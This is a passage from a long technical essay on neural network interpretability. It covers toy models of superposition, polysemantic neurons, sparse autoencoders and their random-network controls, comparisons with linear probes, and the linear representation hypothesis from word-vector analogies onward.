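When only A is active, the network outputs only A. The output of 0.69 is too low, but making every direction about a fifth longer and changing the bias to −0.45 corrects it. When A and C are active together, the network outputs B, which is inactive, instead of A and C.

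The directions of A and C add up to a short arrow pointing exactly along B, so the two hidden numbers are the same as if B alone were active at strength 0.62. Even a better decoder could only guess the more likely cause. Neighbouring features are easier to recover. If A and B are active together, the decoder outputs both at full strength.

Whether storing more features than dimensions works well depends on how rarely the features are active. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the rest, more than one is active in about 2.3% of inputs, and about half of those inputs involve a clashing pair such as A and C. If each is active half the time, more than one is active in 81% of inputs.

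An alternative to the pentagon is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the other three. With features that are either on or off, the pentagon with longer directions is more accurate than this alternative at 5% activity but less accurate at 50%. At 5%, its average squared error is about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the alternative. At 50%, the errors are about 1.5 and 0.75.

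### What theory had not supplied

The first new result was that a network changes its storage strategy abruptly. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and a single dimension. It could store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, and lose both whenever they occurred together. For on/off features of equal importance that are each active with probability *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) for ignoring one and 2*p*² for storing both, so storing both is better when *p* is below 1/3. The team varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features, trained ten networks for each combination, and found sharp boundaries between the strategies, like those between ice, water and steam in a phase diagram.

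The boundaries aren't equally sharp everywhere. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without the bias exactly and found that the best weights change smoothly across one part of the diagram and seem to jump in another. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Compressed sensing also has sharp boundaries, between signals one can almost surely recover in full and signals one almost surely can't. The toy model's boundaries instead concern what happens to a single feature.

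The geometry was stranger. The team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is feature *i*'s direction scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features, including *i*, lie along that direction. In the pentagon it is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5, which gives each feature 1/2.5, or two fifths of a dimension. As the features became sparser, these fractions clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which is a twisted cube), rather than falling smoothly as one might have expected. The 30 dimensions had split into small groups, each with its own shape, and features in different groups did not interfere with each other.

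Some of this looks natural in hindsight. The team noted that an equilateral triangle is the obvious arrangement for three equal features that have to share a plane. The general case resembles the Thomson problem, a century-old puzzle about how electrons spread out on a sphere. But nobody seems to have predicted the shapes for neural networks, and the team wrote that some of its findings had been "quite surprising to us". McGrath also called it surprising that such simple settings were so rich. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main results, so the shapes weren't an artifact of one team's code.

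The most important addition for interpretability was a link to polysemantic neurons. The network described so far has no neurons in the middle because it applies no function to *h*. In another experiment, the team added a ReLU there and trained the network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were common, every neuron handled one feature. When features were active 1% of the time, some neurons were devoted to a single important feature while others mixed many unimportant ones, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one main feature and a few weaker ones, so they seemed to represent a single feature to anyone who checked only their strongest activations. Researchers had already seen that pattern in language models.

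This showed that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons in a network trained on data built to have sparse, independent features. The team thought superposition would likely carry over to real networks but was much less sure that the geometry would, describing it as possibly "too elegant to be true".

### The car and the dogs

The best-known example in a real network is the car circuit in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the term "superposition". A neuron in one of the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another dedicated car neuron.

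Olah and colleagues called this surprising. The network already had a neuron that responded only to cars, but later neurons seemed to mix cars with dogs, which suggested to them that the mixing served a purpose. They proposed that it saved neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place and a later layer could still distinguish them.

Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, because he found nothing in later layers that reads the car feature back out of the dog neurons. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

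The failure to find a reader is the stronger of these points, because the hypothesis requires one. The lack of a second example is weaker evidence, since much of the field had stopped tracing connections between neurons and was training dictionaries to undo superposition, so few people were looking. Still, a mechanism that is supposed to be everywhere should have been found again in six years, and textbooks can no longer rely on the original example as heavily as they do.

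Cammarata also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions represented coarser concepts, not combinations of unrelated ones. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is hard to reconcile with the superposition hypothesis. In the toy model, halving the dimensions roughly halves the number of stored features and leaves them as tightly packed as before, so small networks should mix unrelated features as much as large ones do. However, the toy model can also produce coarse features, because it stores the sum of two features when they usually occur together and there isn't room for both. Different kinds of car share wheels and windows, so an image model may do this more often than independent made-up features would suggest.

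Some evidence from the same network supports the other side. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that don't show up in any single neuron and that fill gaps in the known family. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. So looking at neurons one at a time misses some features in InceptionV1. This doesn't establish superposition, because a feature can be spread over several neurons even in a layer with more neurons than features.

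### The stream or the neurons

In a transformer, superposition could occur in the residual stream or among the MLP neurons. Most of the argument so far concerns the neurons, but the case for superposition is strongest in the residual stream.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer that is using close to its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. Compression would be unnecessary in either place if the network had capacity to spare.

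Her main reasons are that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the first reason. Its MLP neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, with about 112 neurons per dimension, so their output directions must overlap unless nearly all the neurons duplicate one another. Within one layer, the neurons need far less compression, because the hidden layer of an MLP block is 3.5 times as wide as the stream it reads from.

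A neuron that reads from a crowded stream picks up some interference, but its activation function can cut off small values, as the bias and the ReLU do in the pentagon. The argument about noise is that neurons shared between features would add interference at the stage where it should be removed. Linsefors thinks using some form of error correction to remove this added interference probably wouldn't be worth it.

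She also points out that VPD, a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. If the MLP computed many more things than it has neurons, we would expect more subcomponents than neurons. The count could also be low because VPD missed or merged some subcomponents, so this is the reason most likely to change with better tools.

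Linsefors's position fits the results of *Toy Models of Superposition* better than it might seem to. The pentagon network applies no activation function to its hidden numbers, so it is a model of the residual stream. The absolute-value network has neurons and learned to share them among features, so Linsefors has to hold that real transformers don't work like that network to any great extent.

Researchers built a small network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. It outperformed a network that simply handled 50 of the functions, but a later paper, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traces this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, which in effect altered the network's training targets. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. This doesn't undermine the absolute-value experiment, but it suggests caution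 about toy models of shared neurons, because a network can easily look as though it computes in superposition when it is doing something simpler.

### What still speaks for superposition in language models

The oldest argument is about capacity. Language models store information about many rare things. Elhage and colleagues note that these include several of the researchers themselves, who are presumably mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens. Features this rare are hardly ever active at the same time, so they can share dimensions with little interference, and giving each one its own neuron would waste capacity.

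A model can represent more things than it has features, though, because it can combine features. Eight features, one for each of four shapes and four colours, are enough to represent any of the sixteen combinations. A model might likewise represent a minor scientist by combining features for nationality, field and era, without a feature for that person. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

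More direct evidence comes from the early layers, where Gurnee's team found neurons that seemed to identify phrases only in combination with one another. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, since specific phrases are numerous, rare and almost never occur at the same position. Elhage and colleagues had expected many features to share neurons in the first MLP layer for a similar reason. The 2026 audits found that most neurons have one main function, but they covered different, newer models, and an average over a whole model could hide a few early layers where many features share neurons.

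*Toy Models of Superposition* also predicts that mixture-of-experts models will have less superposition than dense models, in which every neuron runs on every token. Adding neurons to a mixture-of-experts model adds little computation, because most of them don't run on any given token, so features have less need to share neurons. Cammarata reports that neurons in the two kinds of model seem about equally easy to interpret. If a careful comparison confirms this, it would be evidence against the idea that neurons are hard to interpret because models have too few of them.

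For the residual stream, the open question is mainly whether the model can still tell overlapping directions apart. In the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai counted 286,000 neurons per token, all writing to a stream only about 5,400 numbers wide. No decoder could recover 286,000 independent values from 5,400 numbers. Compressed sensing doesn't help, because it works only when there are fewer active values than measurements. Later layers must therefore be reading sums of many neurons' outputs. The stream may still contain few enough features at any moment for the pentagon's trick to work, but then those features can't correspond one to one with the neurons that wrote them.

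## Readable features and the random-network test

Elhage and colleagues knew which features their toy networks stored because they had created the features themselves. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have to work out their directions from the activations alone. Since 2023 they have usually done this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have found thousands of features that people can understand. In early 2025 an observer on the forum LessWrong guessed that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability. The guess opens *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a thread about the awkward result that SAEs had also found features with high interpretability scores in networks with random weights.

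### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its own input. The input *x* is a list of activations from one place in the model. The first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*)

Here *E* is a table of weights, and *a* and *b* are constants. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of directions:

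*x′* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The directions *d* all have length 1, and together they form the dictionary. It usually has many more entries than *x* has numbers, so there are endlessly many ways to write the same *x*. Training picks one by minimising

*L* = |*x* − *x′*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which keeps most features at zero on any input. λ sets the balance between the two. Many later SAEs drop the second term and keep only the *k* strongest features.

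The sparsity penalty affects which features a dictionary learns. Suppose a model stores "this word is *the*" along the direction (1, 0) and "this text is about physics" along (0, 1). When "the" appears in a physics text, the activations are (1, 1). A dictionary with those two entries uses both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single entry for "*the* in physics", pointing along the diagonal, uses it at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the combined entry as long as the dictionary has room for it, even though this model stores the two properties separately.

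A large dictionary has too many features for people to read, so researchers automate the job with the method OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons. A language model writes an explanation of each feature, and the interpretability score measures how well that explanation predicts the feature's activations on new text.

### Thousands of features in a one-layer model

Anthropic first tried to avoid superposition altogether. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models to use very few neurons at a time. The researchers had expected each neuron to respond to only one thing and the models to perform somewhat worse. Instead, the neurons usually fired alone but still responded to several unrelated things.

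A neuron that responds to two features can give better predictions than one that responds to a single feature, even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common features, exactly one is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. The model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly in that case and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69.

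The team then trained SAEs on eight billion lists of neuron activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries. The researchers looked most closely at one with 4,096 entries and set aside 460 of them that never or almost never fired.

One author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also judged from an explanation of each feature or neuron which words it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

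One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team trained a second network from a different random start, its dictionary contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

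The features' effects on the model's output are the most convincing evidence. The SAE was trained only on activations, so its training did not favour features that push the model towards sensible words. A feature that fires on Arabic text and also makes Arabic text more likely is hard to explain as an accident of the method.

A well-read person had reason to expect some readable features. Sparse coding had separated the senses of ambiguous words in 2016, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues had reported in 2022 that an SAE could find a large dictionary of features in a one-layer transformer. The gap between 0 and 12 and the kind of features found were harder to foresee. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had not expected to find such features.

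They considered two explanations. The sparsity penalty may have combined things that the model represents separately, as in the physics example. Or the model itself may treat "the" in physics as a unit, because it can then predict the next word more precisely than by adding a guess based on "the" to one based on physics. They thought the second explanation was true to some extent.

Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and published his results alongside the paper. He too found many interpretable features. He called it "pretty surprising" that 92% of all the features were each spread over more than ten neurons. This should have been less surprising to anyone who already believed in superposition, since superposition was the reason for looking beyond single neurons.

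### The model or the data

An SAE can find a pattern in a model's activations simply because the pattern was in the text. Arabic words form a group whether or not a network has learned anything about Arabic. A comment under the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* illustrates this worry with an imaginary model that draws animals. Its later layers use fifty quantities, such as furriness, size and tail length, and have no feature for any particular animal. An SAE trained on those layers might still find "giraffe" and "elephant" features, because each animal is a rare and recognisable combination of the fifty quantities. These features would be easy to read, but they would describe the requests people typed rather than how the model draws.

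Another commenter replied that language models differ from this example because they do many things, but only a few at any moment. Features for Latin grammar and for computer code would then be sparse in the model itself, and the dictionary's limited size would make the SAE less likely to list every combination within each task.

Researchers can test this worry by giving a network random weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of check to interpretability in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier's decision. When Adebayo's team replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some methods still produced plausible maps. Those maps must have come largely from the image, since the network no longer recognised anything. Researchers who trained probes on sentence representations were making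 similar comparisons in the same year.

Bricken and colleagues applied the check to their own SAE. They shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys what the network has learned, and trained a new SAE on the shuffled network. Many of its features fired on a single token such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text, and the team found no interpretation of them that made much sense.

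A group that included Aaron Mueller and David Bau ran a similar test on Pythia-70m, a small language model with several layers. According to a member who described the test under the dialogue, most features from the random network fired on more than 10% of all tokens with no visible pattern. The most interesting ones fired on a single token such as "man". When the group randomised everything except the list of numbers that represents each input word, the best features covered a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making". The features from the trained network looked much better.

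In both experiments, people who looked at the features could see a large difference between the trained and random networks. Readable features that represented more than single words were much more likely if the network had learned something than if it had not.

### High scores without training

Heap and colleagues tested whether the automated scores show the same difference. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each: one with all weights random, one that kept the trained input and output embeddings, and one from before the first step of training. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

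They drew 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each one. The model was then given passages with some words marked and used the explanation to judge whether those words activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of both versions about equally well. For the smallest model, the random versions scored clearly lower.

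These results are consistent with what people saw, because the score measures how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations. If a feature fires only on the word "man", the explanation "fires on *man*" predicts it perfectly. A more abstract feature in a trained network, such as one for broken promises, is far more interesting, but a judge will mispredict some of its activations. A random network can therefore match a trained one on average because its features are simpler.

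The noise control supports this reading. In a random network, each word still enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the residual stream carries that list forward, so an SAE can pick out words at any layer. The control removes this consistency, and the scores collapse even though the network keeps all its trained weights after the input.

Heap and colleagues also directly measured how simple the features were. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activations across tokens, which is 0 bits if the feature fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise the same way.

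They offer two hypotheses for why random networks yield sparse features. The first is that the input is already a sum of sparse features and random layers preserve this. If *x* = *Dz* plus a little noise, where *z* is a long list with few non-zero entries, then multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* plus some other noise. This changes the directions but not the sparse list *z*, so an SAE can still be used to look for it.

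The second hypothesis is that random layers create sparse structure or strengthen existing sparse structure. To test this, the team fed sparse made-up data and random noise through a small random network. Before the network, an SAE could describe the sparse data with far fewer active features than the noise. Afterward, the difference had almost disappeared, and both outputs were fairly sparse. Word vectors from an older language system also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through random layers. The experiments support both hypotheses, and the team leaves open which one matters more in transformers.

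Random networks do less well on some kinds of data. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs were much better at extracting meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because language is full of rare words that are meaningful in themselves, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or tied to any one move.

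The scores surprised Heap's team, but several specialists were less impressed. One contributor to the LessWrong thread noted that Bricken's team had already trained SAEs on random weights in 2023, and that all three random-network features in the new paper's appendix fired on single tokens. The contributor still considered the paper a valid contribution because it ran the control across many layers of a larger model. Another researcher quoted in the thread blamed the way people evaluate SAEs and "would strongly bet" that features from random networks were much worse.

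It is unclear whether the score problem was new. Heap and colleagues write that automated scores did separate trained from random networks in Bricken's one-layer model. But according to a comment under the 2023 dialogue, the scores in that experiment were similar, possibly because of single-token features, and the trained model scored higher only after a correction for them. If the comment is right, a careful reader could have predicted the 2025 result.

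The paper's revised title describes the evidence more precisely than the original did. The original, from January 2025, said that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialised transformers. Heap and colleagues presented the revised paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 under a title saying that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

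### Testing against many random networks

A single random network gives only a rough idea of what chance can produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and argues that researchers should routinely test for such cases.

Some dead salmons can be removed with a standard correction for the number of tests. In one of the paper's examples, an analysis searches many directions in many layers of a random BERT model for correlations with the sentiment of film reviews. If 120 directions are tested at the 5% level, about six should pass by chance, and the correction removes them. It does not help when the random network contains usable information, as it does about individual words. The paper then recommends comparing the trained network with many randomised copies, using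 the p-value introduced earlier.

Suppose a team gives the features of a trained network an average score of 0.80. It then randomises the network 39 times, trains a new SAE each time, and finds that two of the random networks reach 0.80 or more. The p-value is

p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 39) = 0.075

so the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If no random network had reached 0.80, p would have been 1/40, or 0.025.

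Adding one to both counts includes the trained network among the candidates. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the 40 networks, so it would place in the top three with probability 3/40. Without the added ones, a team that ran 39 random networks and saw none do as well would report a p-value of zero, which no finite experiment can justify.

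A p-value can be small even when the difference in scores is small. If all 39 random networks scored between 0.77 and 0.79 and the trained network scored slightly higher, p would be 0.025, even though training had added little to the score. A report should therefore give the difference in scores as well as the p-value.

The test also takes more compute for SAEs than for the probes on which the paper demonstrates it, because each random network needs a new dictionary. The paper mentions alternatives that take less compute, such as randomising only one block of the model, but each tests a narrower question.

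*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar. A deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same activations equally well, and testing against more random networks will not show which one is right. Evidence on how badly this affects SAEs is mixed. A commenter under the 2023 dialogue reported an average similarity above 0.95 between dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that such dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features for a layer of Llama 3 8B. An average similarity is not directly comparable to a share of matching features, but if a feature depends on the SAE's random start, it is doubtful that the feature is part of the model.

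### Passing the test is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) shows what can go wrong even when every null model fails the test. Researchers trained SAEs on four layers of two small Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next word that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. They accepted a label if the word was more than four times as common in those positions as it was overall. For example, if "Paris" is the next word in 0.1% of all positions and in 0.5% of the positions where a feature is active, it is five times as common there, so the label is accepted.

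The team tested this rule on 16 null controls: random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies of real features and features that almost never fire. The rule rejected all 16.

The researchers then asked whether the accepted features did what their labels suggested. On fresh text they removed each feature's contribution and compared how much worse the model became at predicting the labelled word with how much worse it became elsewhere:

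score = (rise in loss on the word − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error

A feature passed if the score was above 1.96 and the loss on the word increased. Each feature had up to three controls from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels.

Of the 405 features the team could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The pass rate ranged from 24% to 58% across the four layers. Labels based on overrepresented words therefore reveal a good deal about what features do, but more than half failed a direct check.

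Some of those failures may have occurred because the removal check missed real effects. The researchers also tested artificial directions designed to affect the chosen word. In the smaller model, the removal check detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the real features passed. The detection rate is probably lower for ordinary features, because their effects are weaker. In the larger model, the artificial directions often had the wrong effect, so the check's sensitivity there is unknown. When the researchers switched features on in places where they are normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two checks.

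The true share of correct labels is therefore likely to be above 45%, though it depends on what "correct" means. Overrepresentation may be enough if the feature is only meant to detect a certain kind of text, but testing a claim about how the model arrives at its next word requires intervening on the model.

### What the features are good for

One way to test a dictionary is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the main dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP layer's benefit, and the largest preserved 94.5%.

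These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the comparison is with a model that has lost the layer entirely. Simple regularities account for most of a language model's improvement over crude guessing, and the abilities that distinguish a strong model from a weaker one account for a small remainder. One participant in the 2023 dialogue roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word statistics would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and found that inserting its reconstructions cut the model's performance to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

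Good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features, the ones that occurred most often. Frequent features contribute most of the variation, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well while missing nearly all the rare features. This matters for safety, where the feature someone is looking for may rarely be active.

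Before 2025, few SAE papers compared the method with simpler ones on practical tasks. Stephen Casper, who also published and scored forecasts about SAE research, criticised this omission. Three studies then made the comparison within a few months.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and steering a model towards them. One of the simplest methods they tested, difference of means, takes the average activation over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. On Google's Gemma 2 models, this method detected concepts with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAE features chosen by their automated labels scored about 0.70. When the team used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAEs reached 0.92, about the same as a classifier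 based only on which words a text contained. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best.

The rise from 0.70 to 0.92 suggests that much of the problem lay in the labels. The dictionaries usually contained a good feature for the concept, but the labels led people to the wrong one.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They focused on difficult conditions, such as few labelled examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They expected SAEs to help there, since a probe built from ready-made concepts should need less data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

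Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 from trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on, while probes limited to a few SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team reduced its work on SAEs as a result.

Few people should have been surprised that SAEs did worse than probes on ordinary data. A probe is trained on examples of the concept it has to detect, while an SAE is trained without information about which concepts it will be used to detect. The failures under difficult conditions were more informative, because researchers had a specific reason to expect SAEs to have an advantage there.

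All three studies started from concepts chosen in advance, and probes are strongest in that setting. Nobody would have trained a probe for "the" in mathematics before an SAE found it. Whether SAEs are better than simpler methods at suggesting what to look for is a separate question. A fair test would have to count the useful discoveries from each method for the same amount of work.

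## Concepts stored as directions

A sparse autoencoder feature, a linear probe and a difference of means are all directions in the space of activations. All three methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers use the hypothesis to justify a method without testing the hypothesis itself.

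The phrase "concepts stored as directions" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is that one can read a property of the input from a weighted sum of the activations. A stronger claim is that moving the activations along the property's direction changes what the model does. The strongest is that networks store all their features this way.

### King minus man plus woman

The idea became famous through word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for individual words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took theirs from a network trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. Researchers already expected similar words to get similar vectors, because a network can then apply what it learns about one word to others like it. Mikolov's team found that the offset from one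 word to another was also roughly the same for many pairs with the same relation:

v(queen) − v(king) ≈ v(woman) − v(man)

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", one computes v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) and finds the nearest word vector. On 8,000 grammatical questions of this kind, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", the best vectors were right 39.6% of the time. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses word counts, reached at most 16.5%, and random guesses from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would almost never be right.

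The team called its results surprising because they were by-products of training the network to predict words. The surprise was reasonable, since similar words could have had similar vectors without the offsets between them pointing in a consistent direction.

### When the answer may be "king"

The usual version of the test excludes the three words in the question as answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) dropped this rule for another set of word vectors. The nearest word was then the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases, and the word whose vector had been added ("woman") in another 5%. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) made the same change with a widely used set of vectors from Google. Accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, and the answer was typically the starting word.

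Nissim's team pointed out that the rule against returning an input word also distorts well-known examples of gender bias. If a program completing "man is to doctor as woman is to" can't return "doctor", it will return some other job. The team stressed that word vectors do contain human biases, but considered analogies a poor way to measure them.

Linzen also tried answering without adding the offset. For plurals, picking the word nearest to the starting word was right 70% of the time, and moving opposite to the offset was right 45% of the time. The full method did better than these shortcuts in every category, so the offset contributed something.

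Without the rule, the test is much stricter. If all word vectors have length 1 and the two offsets are equally long, "queen" scores higher than "king" only when the offsets point within 60° of each other. In 300 dimensions, two random directions are almost always between 80° and 100° apart. Offsets 70° apart are therefore far more alike than chance would produce, but the test still returns "king".

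Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) measured the offsets directly in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They compared true pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, with shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. Shuffled pairs are a good baseline because, if countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even when the pair is mismatched. In several standard sets of word vectors, the true offsets were more parallel than the shuffled ones. The original finding was therefore real but weaker than the king and queen example suggests.

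### Why linear storage became the default

The design of transformers gave people another reason to expect directions. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a transformer scores each candidate for the next word by multiplying its last activation vector *h* by a fixed vector *u* for that word:

score(word) = *h* · *u*(word)

The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

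ln [P(king) / P(queen)] = *h* · (*u*(king) − *u*(queen))

To make "king" more likely relative to "queen", the model has to move *h* along the difference between their vectors, *u*(king) − *u*(queen). Raising the dot product of *h* with that difference by 2 multiplies the odds of "king" over "queen" by about 7.4. If *u*(man) − *u*(woman) is parallel to that difference, the same change in *h* also makes "man" more likely relative to "woman".

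In earlier layers, every attention head and MLP neuron reads the residual stream through a matrix, so it starts from weighted sums. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron can detect it in one step. This makes linear storage convenient, but it doesn't rule out other kinds, because a layer applies an activation function after each sum, and thousands of neurons together can recognise a curved shape.

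Theorists have tried to derive linear structure from the way models learn. For word vectors, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, imagined a topic vector *c* that drifts slowly as a text goes on. At each step, the chance of producing word *w* is proportional to e^(*c* · v(*w*)). If the word vectors point evenly in all directions of a *d*-dimensional space, averaging over topics gives

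ln [P(*w*, *w′*) / (P(*w*) P(*w′*))] ≈ v(*w*) · v(*w′*) / *d*

The left side measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose replacing "king" with "queen" changes the chance of finding any third word nearby by the same factor as replacing "man" with "woman". Then v(king) − v(queen) and v(man) − v(woman) have nearly the same dot product with every word vector. Since word vectors point in all directions, the two differences must be nearly equal.

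In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption of an even spread because it implies that all the main patterns in a table of word associations are equally strong. In real tables, their strength varies widely, and the strongest have recognisable meanings. The team instead derives analogies by describing each word with a list of attributes, which in this example would include being royal and being male.

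Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues still called linearity "a surprising observation" in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), where they studied next-word prediction itself. In their setup, each possible next word corresponds to a list of yes/no concepts, and the context settles some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. They proved that if a language model has learned the same odds of male to female in every context that leaves sex open, then differences such as *u*(king) − *u*(queen) are parallel, at least within the space that those contexts span.

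These odds aren't constant in real text, so the team gave a second argument. Some contexts rule out one answer, and the model can push that answer's probability towards zero only by making the difference in scores ever larger. In a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, eventually enlarges these differences along one shared direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. They were also aligned in Llama 2, though less closely.

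Neither derivation explains why probes and steering usually work best in middle layers, as Lee and colleagues report. Word vectors have no layers, and Jiang's team assigns each context a vector directly, as if from a lookup table. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 for traits including refusal and sycophancy. The survey also notes that the non-linear representations reported so far were most often in the last layer, where the proofs apply. Nobody has yet explained this pattern.

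### Reading a property

Plenty of evidence shows that weighted sums can recover properties of a text. Lee and colleagues list successful probes for sentiment, political leaning, truthfulness, places on a map and positions in a board game. But a probe's success may not depend on anything the network learned, as the comparison with randomised copies of BERT showed for sentiment.

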